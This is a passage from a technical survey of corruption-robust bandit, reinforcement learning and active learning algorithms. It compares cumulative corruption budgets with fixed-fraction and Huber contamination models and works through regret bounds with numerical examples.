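Measuring regret on clean rewards instead of corrupted ones adds at most 2C, so P ≤ S + √(2·S·C) + 2C. This bound is again linear in C, but without the factor K. In the two-arm example, S is about 138. With C = 130, the regret is at most about 330 on corrupted rewards and 590 on clean ones, compared with 100,000 for the elimination algorithm under attack.

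The √C bound is also compatible with the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues, because the √C bound applies to regret averaged over runs. Some runs have regret of order C, and others have large negative regret that offsets it.

Comparing two bounds therefore requires checking which rewards each one counts. Gupta and colleagues argue that clean rewards are the right ones to count for both click fraud and fake reviews. By that standard, a √C bound gives no better guarantee than one linear in C.

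### Linear bandits: why ordinary regression pays C√T

With thousands of possible actions, a learner cannot try each one many times. In a *linear bandit*, every action is a vector x of d features, and its mean reward is ⟨θ, x⟩, the inner product with an unknown vector θ. An observation about one article on a news site then also carries information about other articles with similar features. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, allow the set of available actions to change from round to round. The learner takes action xₜ and observes

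yₜ = ⟨θ, xₜ⟩ + noise + cₜ.

The corruption cₜ is strong, the budget is C = Σ|cₜ|, and regret counts clean rewards.

The standard algorithm estimates θ by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large estimates. It keeps the matrix Vₜ = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over past rounds, and for each action x it computes the *bonus*

b(x) = √(xᵀ Vₜ⁻¹ x).

The bonus b(x) is larger when the data contain less information about the reward of x. If the learner has taken a unit-length action m times and no similar action, that action's bonus is about 1/√m. The learner takes the action with the highest value of ⟨θ̂ₜ, x⟩ + β·b(x), where θ̂ₜ is the estimate of θ. It may therefore choose an action because its estimated reward is high or because little is known about it. The radius β must be large enough that the estimated reward of any action x is off by at most β·b(x).

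The cost of corruption follows from the size of β. Constants and logarithms are left out below.

1. Random noise alone requires a radius of about √d.
2. Corruption cᵢ in round i adds at most |cᵢ|·b(xᵢ) to the required radius. In the early rounds, a bonus can be as large as a constant, so the total addition can reach order C.
3. The radius therefore has to be about √d + C.
4. The regret in round t is at most 2β·b(xₜ), and the bonuses of all the actions taken add up to at most √(dT), whichever actions they are.
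5. The total regret is at most (√d + C)·√(dT) = d√T + C√(dT).

The term C√(dT) arises because corruption in a few rounds enlarges the radius, which makes the learner explore more than necessary in all T rounds. Earlier algorithms, which He et al. use for comparison, have regret bounds with a similar term, dC√T.

### Weighting each sample by confidence

Step 2 is expensive because an attacker can concentrate its changes on actions with large bonuses, where a single observation has the most influence on the estimate. He and colleagues limit this influence by giving the observation from round t the weight

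wₜ = min{1, α/b(xₜ)}

in the regression, with a threshold α that the learner sets in advance. Observations of familiar actions keep a weight of 1, and observations of unfamiliar ones count for less.

Corruption cᵢ now adds at most |cᵢ|·wᵢ·b(xᵢ) ≤ α|cᵢ| to the required radius, so all the corruptions together add at most αC. With α = √d/C, this bound equals √d, the same as for the noise, so the radius stays of order √d.

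Lower weights also slow down learning, and this is where the learner pays. In rounds with full weight, the bonuses still add up to at most √(dT). In the other rounds, wₜ·b(xₜ) = α, so

b(xₜ) = wₜ·b(xₜ)²/α.

The sum of wₜ·b(xₜ)² is at most about d, because every observation adds to Vₜ in proportion to its weight and thereby shrinks later bonuses. The bonuses in these rounds therefore add up to at most d/α = √d·C. Multiplying both sums by the radius √d gives

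√d·(√(dT) + √d·C) = d√T + dC.

The corruption now affects the regret through a separate term that does not grow with T, except logarithmically.

With d = 10, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the corruption term C√(dT) for ordinary regression is about 3.2 million. That is more than the number of rounds, so its bound gives no useful guarantee. With weighting, the terms d√T and dC are each 10,000, so the bound is 20,000, or an average loss of 0.02 per round. The threshold α is about 0.003, so an observation with a bonus of 0.1 receives a weight of about 0.03.

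The algorithm uses C to set α. When C is known, the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. He and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d√T for learning without corruption and one of order dC for the corruption, the latter from Bogunovic and others in 2021. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best available one by at least Δ, the same algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ + dC.

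### Why seeing the action helps the attacker

The lower bound dC holds even when the actions are d orthogonal vectors. Trying one action then reveals nothing about the others, so this is an ordinary bandit problem with d arms. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0. The attacker has a budget of C = 100 and wants to make the good arm look like the others. The learner sees no difference between the arms, so it draws them uniformly at random.

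A strong attacker waits until the learner draws the good arm and then changes the reward from 0.5 to 0. Its budget covers 200 such draws. The learner takes about 2,000 rounds to make them and loses about 900 in reward.

A weak attacker has to make its change before the learner draws an arm. Under the budget defined by Lykouris and colleagues, it uses 0.5 every round, whichever arm the learner draws. Its budget runs out after 200 rounds, when the learner has lost only about 90. With d arms, the strong attacker gains a factor of d over the weak one.

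Randomness protects the learner here. With a fixed order of arms, a weak attacker would know when the learner was going to pull the good arm and could do as much damage as a strong attacker.

### Five ways to measure the same corruption

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that strong and weak corruption can be described as two ways of counting the same attacker's changes. Before each round, the attacker plans a change cₜ(a) for every action a. The strong measure counts only the change to the action aₜ that the learner takes, while the weak measure counts the largest change planned for any action. Waiting to see the action does not help the attacker, because it could have planned its response to each action in advance.

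They sort earlier work on linear bandits by five measures. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 rounds, the attacker plans to change the reward of one action by 1, and the learner takes that action in 10 of those 100 rounds.

| Measure | Definition | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Σₜ \|cₜ(aₜ)\| | Changes the learner meets (strong) | 10 |
| C∞ | Σₜ maxₐ \|cₜ(a)\| | Largest planned change in each round (weak) | 100 |
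| C_sq | √(T · Σₜ cₜ(aₜ)²) | Squared changes the learner meets | 316 |
| C_sq,∞ | √(T · Σₜ maxₐ cₜ(a)²) | Squares of the largest planned changes | 1,000 |
| C_ms | T · maxₜ,ₐ \|cₜ(a)\| | Largest single change, charged in every round | 10,000 |

In this table, Lykouris and colleagues' budget is C∞, and He and colleagues' is C. All five measures would be equal if the attacker made the same change to every action in every round. They differ only when the corruption is uneven, and C_ms is then the most pessimistic because a single large change counts as if it happened every time.

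For a fixed set of actions, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order

d√T + min{dC, √d·C∞},

and neither corruption term can be improved, apart from logarithms. Since C is never larger than C∞, either term can be the smaller one. In the example, dC is 10d and √d·C∞ is 100√d, and they are equal at d = 100. For d = 25, the strong measure gives the better bound (250 against 500), and for d = 400 the weak one does (2,000 against 4,000).

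The algorithm works in epochs that double in length. In each epoch, it draws actions at random from a distribution chosen to estimate every remaining action reasonably well. It then fits θ by least squares and drops the actions that look clearly worse than the best. The learner must supply either dC or √d·C∞, which sets how much worse an action must look to be dropped.

The rates d and √d come from the weight of each observation in the estimate. In an epoch of m rounds, changing an observed reward by c shifts the estimated reward of an action by c times a weight, divided by m. The weight depends on which action the learner drew. It can be as large as d, but its average size over the random draw is at most √d. A strong attacker can wait for the draws with the largest weight, while a weak attacker gets only the average weight. For example, with 100 actions at right angles and equal probabilities,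 the estimate for an action uses the 1% of rounds in which the learner drew it, each with weight 100, so the average weight is 1. For some other sets of actions, the damage from weak corruption does reach √d per unit of corruption.

A deterministic algorithm cannot achieve the √d·C∞ rate. The attacker can compute the next action and plan a change to that action alone, which makes C∞ equal to C. The lower bound for strong corruption then applies, so the regret is at least of order d√T + dC∞. The confidence-weighted algorithm of He and colleagues is deterministic given the past data, so it cannot achieve the rate. Neither can earlier elimination algorithms that fix how often to try each action but not the order, if they run through the actions on a predictable schedule. Deterministic algorithms can achieve a rate of d√T + √d·C_sq, but C_sq can be much larger than C∞ when the corruption comes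 in a few large changes.

When the set of actions changes from round to round, the best rate under weak corruption is less clear. Liu and colleagues left a gap between the upper bound of d√T + dC∞ from He and colleagues and a lower bound of order d√T + √d·C∞.

### When the clean rewards change too

So far θ has been fixed, and only the corruption has been adversarial. In an *adversarial linear bandit*, an adversary that knows the history may also change θ in every round. The learner competes with the single action that does best over all T rounds. Corruption is added on top of this, and it differs from a change in θ in two ways. It can alter the reward of one action without altering those of similar actions, and it distorts what the learner observes but not the rewards that count towards regret.

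Liu and colleagues were the first to obtain bounds for this problem that grow linearly in C or C∞. Under weak corruption, they achieved d√T + √d·C∞, the same rate as for fixed θ. Under strong corruption, they achieved only √(d³T) + dC and asked whether d√T + dC was possible. For d = 100 and a million rounds, √(d³T) is also a million, so the bound is vacuous, while d√T is 100,000.

In October 2026, Di and Gu proved that a bound of d√T + dC is possible when the learner knows C. The obstacle was that standard algorithms divide each observation by the probability of the action taken, which gives rarely chosen actions a large weight. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, one unit of corruption can shift the estimate by 1,000.

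Di and Gu's algorithm gives every action a radius, a number that can grow over time but never shrink. It builds its estimates so that a change of size c to the observed reward shifts the estimate for action i by at most 3c times the radius of i, whichever action the learner drew. Over all rounds, corruption can therefore shift the estimated total for action i by at most 3C times the final radius of i. Because the learner knows C, it can include an offsetting term of this size in the rule that sets its probabilities. The regret this adds depends on how much the radii grow, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. Di and Gu show that this weighted growth is at most of order d, up to logarithms, which gives the term dC.

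For a finite set of K actions, the regret is of order √(dT·log K) + dC. To handle an infinite set, Di and Gu replace it with a fine grid of actions, which gives regret of order d√T + dC. The grid grows exponentially with d, so the method is impractical in high dimensions. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for strong corruption, but its regret is of order d³√T + d^2.5·C. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve d√T + dC.

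## Does a cumulative budget include the fixed-fraction model as a special case?

A theorem stated in terms of a cumulative budget C would be more useful if it also covered every attacker limited to a fraction ε of the data. Ye and colleagues write that their cumulative formulation for offline reinforcement learning "subsumes" both misspecification and the contamination of a fixed fraction of the data. This is correct when one altered sample can change the data by only a limited amount and the budget covers everything the attacker can do. Several standard models violate one of these conditions.

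### Why a fraction fits inside a budget

Suppose that altering a sample changes it by at most B, on whatever scale the budget uses. An attacker limited to a fraction ε alters at most εn samples, and the others cost nothing. The total is therefore

C = Σᵢ (size of the change to sample i) ≤ εn · B.

For ratings between 0 and 1, B is 1, so an attacker who alters 1% of a million ratings uses at most 10,000.

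A misspecified model might assume a straight line where the truth is slightly curved. If it is off by at most γ at every sample, the errors over n samples add up to at most γn. With γ = 0.01 and a million samples, this bound is also 10,000.

Gibbs and Su (2002) prove the same inequality for distributions in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. Total variation distance is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest possible average distance that probability has to move. If no two values are more than B apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most B times the total variation distance. The proof pairs each draw from one distribution with a draw from the other. The distance between the two draws is 0 when they are equal and at most B when they differ, so the average distance is at most B times the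 probability that they differ.

Ye and colleagues model the data as n episodes of H steps each. Their budget C adds up, over all steps, how much corruption changes the sum of the expected reward and the next state's value. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so as long as the corrupted rewards stay in that range, altering one step adds at most 2 to C, and altering a fraction ε of all steps adds at most 2εnH. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the conversion ε = C/(nH) that Ye and colleagues use.

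A count budget needs a margin to cover Huber contamination, because the number of outliers is random. For a million samples at ε = 1%, a budget of 10,500 is enough with a probability above 99.9999%. But Lykouris and colleagues require the budget to hold in every possible run, and no budget below a million does. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by treating C as random and stating their bound in terms of its realized value. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), which studies a standard reinforcement learning method, uses a margin instead. To handle Huber contamination, it runs an estimator designed for a fixed fraction, but increases the fraction by half. It also splits the allowed failure probability equally between the estimator and the chance of too many outliers.

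### Unbounded values

When B is infinite, as with the incomes mentioned earlier, the inequality does not limit C. Altering even one sample in a million can exceed any magnitude budget. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which a distribution puts probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on 0. As n grows, its total variation distance from the distribution that puts all its probability on 0 approaches 0, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

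*CRIMED* (2023), a paper on bandits with unbounded corruption, therefore treats corruption with a limited total shift as a separate setting from unbounded corruption of some observations. The claim of Ye and colleagues has the same problem, because the fixed-fraction model they refer to, from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lets the attacker enter any real number as a reward.

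The learner can often restore a bound on the size of each corruption by clipping. If clean rewards always lie between 0 and 1, it can replace any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0. Clipping doesn't change the clean rewards, and it keeps every altered reward within 1 of its clean value.

Clipping also works when the clean rewards are unbounded but rarely extreme. Suppose mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is standard Gaussian. The chance that any of a million noise terms exceeds 6 in size is about 0.2%, so clipping to the range from −6 to 7 almost never affects clean data. B is then 13, and altering 1% of the million rewards changes the clipped rewards by at most 130,000 in total. The range only has to grow like √log n. Liu and colleagues assume bounded noise and corruption for simplicity, but note that their results extend to unbounded corruption when the noise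 has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

With heavier tails, clipping also distorts the clean data. Suppose the learner knows only that the mean lies between −1 and 1 and that the variance is at most 1. Clipping to [−b, b] shifts the clean mean by at most 2/b, and the outliers shift the average by at most 2bε. With b = 1/√ε, the two shifts add up to at most 4√ε, so the budget argument still matches the order of the error floor for bounded variance. However, it needs a much larger budget, up to 200,000 for a million samples at ε = 1%.

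### Altered inputs and actions

The budget of He and colleagues counts only changes to rewards. Suppose an attacker leaves every outcome in a medical dataset alone but swaps the names of two treatments in some records. This changes no rewards, so it uses none of the budget, yet in those records the learner credits each treatment with the other's results.

Ye and colleagues count changes to rewards and next states, but measure both at the states and actions that the data collector encountered. They leave robustness to additional shifts in those states and actions as an open problem. The attacker in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* can replace the whole record, including the state, action, reward and next state.

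One possible repair is to treat a swapped record as a genuine record of the treatment it now names, with a corrupted outcome. The swap then uses at most 1 unit of the budget. However, the theorem must hold for a dataset whose treatments the attacker has partly chosen. If only 1% of the records concern a certain drug, the attacker can change the treatment named in all of them, and a guarantee that assumes good coverage of that drug no longer applies.

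Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, define attackers by a cost function. It assigns a cost to changing any sample x into any other sample y, and the attacker's average cost per sample may not exceed 1. If every change costs 1/ε, the attacker can alter at most a fraction ε of the samples, which is exactly strong contamination. If changing an input has infinite cost and changing only a label costs 1/ε, the attacker can alter at most a fraction ε of the labels and nothing else. A cost proportional to the distance between x and y gives a magnitude budget. So some cumulative budget always reproduces the fixed-fraction model, but a given paper's budget may use different costs.

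### What the attacker has seen

In the fixed-fraction model of *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker reads the finished dataset before choosing which records to replace. In Ye and colleagues' model, the attacker acts while the data are being collected. It sees the current state and action, then alters the reward and the next state before the collector sees them, which affects the rest of the episode. Ye and colleagues say that this makes their setting different, so it is too strong to say that their formal model "subsumes" the fixed-fraction one.

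Each attacker can do something the other cannot. An attacker who acts during data collection can change the second state of a 50-step episode, making almost every later record differ from what it would have been. Ye and colleagues' budget counts only the first step, because the later ones follow the true dynamics. An attacker who receives the finished dataset would have to replace all those records to get the same effect. But this attacker can search the whole dataset for the outcomes most useful to alter, including ones that did not exist when the earlier records were made.

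Blanc and Valiant show that, for independent samples and any cost function, seeing the sample before choosing the changes gives an attacker only a limited advantage. An algorithm that works against an attacker who must commit to its changes before the sample is drawn can be made to work against one who sees the sample, by collecting more data and running the algorithm on a random part of it. Their bound on the data required is polynomial, but it grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 samples, the bound is on the order of a trillion, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

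Some increase in sample size is unavoidable when the attacker can see the sample. Blanc and Valiant consider a distribution that is uniform over an unknown number of values, at most m, when the attacker can delete a fraction of the sample. Ignoring logarithmic factors, estimating that number takes √m samples if the attacker commits before seeing the sample, and m samples if the attacker sees it first. For m = 1,000,000, that is a thousand samples versus a million. A learner with a small sample estimates the number of values from repeats, and an attacker who sees the repeats can delete them.

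In bandit problems, the choice between the strong and the weak measure also matters. Suppose the learner takes a certain arm in 1% of a million rounds, and the attacker plans in every round to change that arm's reward from 1 to 0. The attacker then alters 1% of the observed rewards, and the strong measure C is 10,000, consistent with the inequality. The weak measure C∞ is 1,000,000 because it also counts planned changes to rewards the learner never observes. The proof above does not apply to C∞, since it assumes that unaltered samples add nothing to the total.

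The same thing happens in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) measures the corruption in each round as the largest change to the probability of a label, over all possible inputs. An attacker who flips the labels of one rare type of input, making up 1% of the data, uses 1 unit of the budget per round, or n over n rounds. If every label has a 1% chance of coming from an arbitrary distribution, whatever the input, the attack uses at most 0.01 per round. The paper calls this second case misspecification, but it is also Huber contamination of the labels. A budget of 0.01n covers it with no extra margin, because the budget counts changes in probability rather than the flips that occur.

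### Small changes to every sample

The fixed-fraction model does not include the cumulative budget as a special case, even for bounded data. In the restaurant ratings example, a small shift to every rating fits a modest magnitude budget but gives ε = 100%. Gibbs and Su note that, on a continuous scale, no general inequality bounds total variation distance by Wasserstein distance. For example, a distribution that is always 0 and one that is always 0.000001 are almost identical in Wasserstein distance, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

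An inequality does exist if there is a smallest possible change b. Each altered sample then costs at least b, so

ε ≤ C/(nb).

Five-star ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 can change only in steps of 0.25, so a magnitude budget of 10,000 allows at most 40,000 alterations, or 4% of a million ratings. For yes-or-no labels, every change has size 1, so the magnitude budget and the count budget are the same.

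If changes can be arbitrarily small, a budget of C guarantees only that at most C/t samples move by more than t. For example, if the average change is 0.01, at most 10% of the samples can move by more than 0.1. The attack then amounts to arbitrary changes to up to 10% of the data, plus changes of at most 0.1 to the rest. A fixed-fraction theorem for ε = 10% doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes the other 90% are unchanged.

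Some researchers therefore use both limits at once. Nietert and colleagues let the attacker replace a fraction ε of the samples and shift the rest by ρ on average. For mean estimation under bounded variance, their efficient algorithm has an error of order √ε + ρ, plus sampling error. They suspected that the best rate for data with lighter tails might be computationally out of reach. Pittas and Pensia proved that it is not. For data with identity covariance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the error can be as low as order

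ε√log(1/ε) + ρ + √(d/n),

and a family of existing fixed-fraction algorithms achieves it after a change to one parameter. This was not obvious, because those algorithms rely on the unreplaced samples having a limited covariance. An average shift of ρ can consist of a few very large moves, which inflate the covariance. Pittas and Pensia show that a large, well-behaved subset of the samples always remains, and that this is enough for the algorithms to work.

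### A conversion table

For a finished dataset of n samples, a count budget of C corrupted samples is the same limit as a contamination fraction of ε = C/n, whichever parts of a sample the attacker alters. The two limits differ only when the size of the dataset changes.

Every conversion below assumes that the attacker has the same information and acts at the same time in both models.

| Conversion | Rule | Condition | Example with n = T = 1,000,000 |
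|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction to count budget | C = εn | The size of the dataset is fixed | 1% gives 10,000 |
| Fraction to magnitude budget | C ≤ εnB | No alteration exceeds B, the budget prices everything the attacker can alter, and unaltered samples cost nothing | 1% gives 10,000 if B = 1, and no finite budget if values are unbounded |
| Huber rate to count budget | C = εn plus a margin | Holds with high probability, not in every run | 1% gives 10,500 |
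| Misspecification to magnitude budget | C ≤ γn | The error is at most γ in every sample | γ = 0.01 gives 10,000 |
| Count budget to fraction | ε = C/n | The size of the dataset is fixed | 10,000 gives 1% |
| Magnitude budget to fraction | ε ≤ C/(nb) | Every alteration is at least b | 10,000 gives 4% if b = 0.25, and up to 100% if there is no smallest change |
| Regret to average loss | Regret(T)/T | Regret counts clean rewards | A regret of 110,000 gives 0.11 per round |

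The regret in the last row comes from the bound d√T + dC of He and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10 and C = 10,000. Dividing by T and substituting C = εT gives an average loss of

d/√T + dε.

The first term is 0.01 and shrinks as T grows, but the second stays at 0.1 and acts as an error floor. If a bound is stated in terms of corrupted rewards instead, the average loss in clean rewards can be higher by up to 2C/T, or 0.02 here.

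The result averages over all rounds, including early ones when the learner was still exploring, so it does not directly describe the last action. If the available actions and their mean rewards stay the same, the learner can pick one of its T past actions at random and keep playing it. The expected suboptimality of that choice equals the average regret.

### When the wider guarantee is weaker

If every fixed-fraction attacker fits within a budget, any guarantee for that budget also holds against fixed-fraction attackers. It may not be the best guarantee for the fixed-fraction model, because it must also cover attackers who shift every sample. Lower bounds carry over in the other direction, because an attacker with the corresponding budget can do any damage that a fixed-fraction attacker can. Ye and colleagues obtained their lower bound by adapting one from the fixed-fraction model.

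Suppose a million ratings roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a Huber attacker replaces 1% of them. The corresponding magnitude budget is about 10,000. No theorem for that budget can guarantee an error below 0.01, because the budget also allows an attacker to add 0.01 to every rating. Under 1% Huber contamination, the median's error floor is 0.0127 standard deviations, or about 0.0013, which is nearly eight times smaller because 99% of the ratings are still genuine.

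The loss is greater in high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a standard Gaussian sample typically lies about √d = 100 from the mean. An attacker who moves 1% of the samples that far in the same direction causes an average shift of 1, and a budget that allows this also allows a shift of 1 to every sample. The budget theorem therefore cannot guarantee a corruption error below order 1. The efficient fixed-fraction algorithms keep this error to order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.02 for ε = 0.01.

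Published bounds don't have to follow this pattern, because a proof for the narrower model may be loose. In offline reinforcement learning, for example, Ye and colleagues report a bound with a better dependence on corruption than the earlier fixed-fraction result.

Misspecification in linear bandits shows how the loss can depend on the choice of budget. He and colleagues note that their algorithm handles misspecification if the learner sets C = γT, which gives a corruption term of dγT. They also cite algorithms designed for misspecification, for which the term is only √d·γT. For d = 100 and γ = 0.001, these terms are 0.1 and 0.01 per round. The extra factor of √d comes from using the strong measure. A misspecified model has an error of at most γ for every action in every round, so the weak measure C∞ is also at most γT. For a fixed set of actions, the √d·C∞ term of Liu and colleagues then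 becomes √d·γT, which matches the rate of the specialized algorithms.

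## How do the growth and the timing of corruption change the guarantee?

A count budget C and a contamination fraction ε = C/n differ only when the dataset grows, because a theorem stated in C does not specify how C depends on n. The guarantee can also depend on when the corruption arrives.

### Four rates of growth

Suppose a learner's error is at most

1/√n + C/n,

where the first term is the sampling error and the second is the effect of corruption. The table below sets all constants to 1, so its numbers are only illustrative. It compares four attackers who each corrupt 100 samples out of 10,000 but behave differently when the dataset grows to a million.

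| Growth of C | C at n = 10,000 | Error bound | C at n = 1,000,000 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, C = 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.0011 |
| C = √n | 100 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| C = n^(3/4)/10 | 100 | 0.02 | 3,162 | 0.0042 |
| C = εn with ε = 1% | 100 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

If C is constant, corruption soon has little effect on the bound, accounting for less than a tenth of it at a million samples. If C grows like √n, the corruption term shrinks as fast as the sampling error, so the rate of learning stays the same. The error still tends to zero for any *sublinear* C (one that grows more slowly than n), but if C grows faster than √n, the corruption term determines how fast. With C = n^(3/4)/10, sixteen times as much data cuts the sampling error by a factor of four but the corruption term only by a factor of two. With C = εn, the bound never falls below an error floor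 of 1%.

These boundaries change if the corruption term has a different form. For Q-learning with Huber-contaminated rewards of bounded variance, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves an error bound of order 1/√T + √ε and shows that no method can avoid the √ε term. If ε is written as C/T, that term becomes √(C/T). It still goes to zero when C grows more slowly than T, but it exceeds the sampling error of 1/√T once C exceeds 1. Even a constant amount of corruption can therefore slow learning. For example, C = 100 adds 0.1 to the error at T = 10,000 and 0.01 at T = 1,000,000, which is ten times the sampling error in both cases.

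### When the learner chooses which labels to see

The formula 1/√n + C/n does not depend on the order of the samples. That is reasonable for a learner that sees all the data, but not for one whose early conclusions determine what it sees later. Chen and colleagues compare the two cases in their work on active learning. The n inputs arrive one at a time. A passive learner receives every label, while an active learner decides on the spot whether to request one, since labels cost money. Both choose from a finite set of classifiers. Let R* be the lowest error rate in the set, measured on clean labels. The learner is scored by its *excess error*, the amount by which its clean error rate exceeds R*. The attacker plans all its changes before the first round. As before, the largest change to any label's probability in each round counts against the attacker's budget.

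The passive learner picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If C is at most n/8, corruption adds excess error of order R*·C/n, which tends to zero when C is sublinear in n. Timing makes no difference, because the number of mistakes a classifier makes doesn't depend on the order of the data.

The factor R* comes from how this budget counts corruption. If the best classifier never errs, a budget of n/8 allows the label of any given kind of input to be changed at most one time in eight on average, so most labels remain right and the best classifier still fits them best. With R* = 5% and C = n/100, the corruption term is about 0.0005, ignoring constants. A strong-contamination attacker with the same 1% could cause an excess error of order 1%, because it could make every alteration on the few inputs where two good classifiers disagree. Under the budget of Chen and colleagues,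 targeting those inputs uses as much of the budget as changing every label.

RobustCAL, a standard active learning algorithm, keeps a list of classifiers that might still be the best and requests a label only when classifiers on the list disagree. At times spaced a constant factor apart, it permanently deletes every classifier that has made clearly more mistakes than the current leader, so it has the same weakness as the bandit algorithm that eliminates arms. Suppose the attacker corrupts only the first 1,000 labels out of a million. This barely affects the passive learner, since C/n is 0.1%, but RobustCAL may delete the best classifier within those 1,000 rounds and cannot restore it using later data.

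Chen and colleagues therefore also require that, at every time t when the algorithm deletes classifiers, the corruption so far be at most t/8. The attack on the first 1,000 labels violates this condition until t = 8,000. An attacker who shifts label probabilities by 1/8 in every round satisfies it, although the total corruption over a million rounds is 125,000. Under the condition, a modified RobustCAL is as accurate as the passive learner and requests only about R*n + log n labels, ignoring constants and further logarithms. For R* = 5%, that is on the order of 50,000 labels out of a million. The result assumes that classifiers close to the best one disagree with it on only a small share of the inputs.

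The original RobustCAL can fail even when the condition holds. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example of the following kind.

1. In 64% of inputs, type A, the clean label is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. Another 1% are type B and 35% are type C, and these always have label 1.
2. Classifier h₁ labels everything 1 and has an error rate of 32%. Classifier h₂ labels types A and B as 0 and has an error rate of 33%, so h₁ is better.
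3. The attacker lowers the chance of label 1 on type A from 16/32 to 15/32. This uses 1/32 of a unit per round, well within the limit of t/8.
4. The measured error rates are now about 34% for h₁ and 31% for h₂. The original algorithm tolerates a difference that shrinks like 1/√t, so it eventually deletes h₁.

The modified algorithm also tolerates a difference of half the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, which is 32.5 percentage points here, so h₁ stays on the list. If the attacker stops, h₁ again fits the passive learner's data better once the corrupted rounds make up less than a quarter of the total, but the original algorithm never recovers.

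A second algorithm from the same paper, CALruption, needs no condition on timing. Using an idea from the bandit algorithm of Gupta, Koren and Talwar, it lowers the probability of requesting labels that would only help to judge classifiers that look bad, but it never deletes a classifier. For a target accuracy α, its excess error is at most α + 24C/n, and it requests about (R*)²n + log n + C labels. In the attack on the first 1,000 labels, corruption adds at most 0.024 to the error and about 1,000 to the number of labels requested.

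This robustness requires more unlabelled inputs, on the order of 1/α² instead of R*/α² + 1/α. For α = 1% and R* = 5%, that is 10,000 instead of 600, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues do not know whether the extra inputs are necessary. They also assume that the attacker cannot react to the learner's requests, and leave the case where it can as an open problem.

### Bandits with a constant share of corrupt rewards

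A constant ε leaves an error floor in estimation, but in a bandit problem the long-run average regret can still be zero, because the learner only has to find the best arm, not measure its mean exactly. If two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5 and contamination shifts each estimate by 0.01, the better arm still looks better, so the bias does not reduce the clean reward.

Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, prove a result of this kind against an attacker that knows all past and future rewards, sees the learner's action, and can enter any number as a reward. Their motivating example is online education, where some students or paid participants rate lessons carelessly. The learner estimates each arm's mean with a robust method, such as averaging after discarding the highest and lowest values, and takes the arm with the highest plausible mean. It needs to know an upper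 bound on ε.

If ε is small enough relative to the smallest gap Δ, the regret on clean rewards is of order √(KT·log T). For rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

ε ≤ Δ/(4(Δ + 4)),

or about 0.6% for a gap of 0.1. The proof also gives a bound that grows only with log T when the gap is fixed. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.5%, it is about 2,200 for a million rounds and 2,900 for a hundred million.

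Substituting C = εT into a budget bound gives a much worse figure. The additive bound of Gupta, Koren and Talwar contains the term K·C, which in this example is 10,000 for a million rounds and 1,000,000 for a hundred million. Under a budget, the coin-toss attack on the first 2C rounds forces this linear growth, so a sharper proof could not remove it.

Niss and Tewari rule out that attack by requiring that, for every arm and at every time t, at most a fraction ε of the rewards the learner has received from that arm so far be corrupt. With ε = 5%, the first 19 rewards from each arm must be clean, and the attacker may alter one reward once the learner has pulled the arm 20 times. The attacker also cannot concentrate on a rarely chosen arm. Over 10,000 rounds, a 5% cap on the whole dataset would allow 500 alterations, enough to rewrite every reward from an arm that the learner pulled 400 times,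 whereas the per-arm cap allows only 20 on that arm.

The cap matters in practice as well as in the proof. In simulations with 1,000 rounds, Niss and Tewari tested an attacker who broke the cap by placing all the corruption at the start. Every algorithm they tested, including their own, did badly.

### When contamination hides the best arm

The guarantee fails when ε is large compared with the gap. Niss and Tewari illustrate this with two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with probability p and the second with probability p − ε. If p = 0.6 and ε = 10%, the second arm's clean probability is 0.5. The attacker changes 10% of the second arm's rewards from 0 to 1, which raises its share of ones to 60%, the same as the first arm's. A learner that doesn't know which arm is better must then choose the worse one at least half the time in one of the two possible cases, for a regret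 of about 50,000 over a million rounds.

The attacker has to see the clean rewards to do this. If it overwrote a random 10% of the second arm's rewards with ones, half of them would have been ones already, and the share of ones would rise only to 55%. The cap at every time t also makes the imitation slightly imperfect when the gap is exactly ε. To imitate coin tosses, the attacker must change rewards at random, and the share it changes would sometimes exceed 10% by chance. If the gap is a little smaller than ε, this happens only rarely after the early rounds, and the learner still cannot reliably tell the arms apart.

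The cap applies to each arm separately, so the attacker can also lower the better arm's rewards and hide gaps of up to about 2ε. For example, it can make arms with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 both look like 0.5.

For ε below 1/4 and any gaps, Niss and Tewari give a regret of order

σ√(KT) + εσT/(1 − 4ε),

ignoring logarithms, where σ measures the spread of the clean rewards. The linear term appears because the learner may never identify the best arm. The loss per round is still only of order εσ, since contamination can hide only gaps of about that size.

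### Logarithmic regret under Huber contamination

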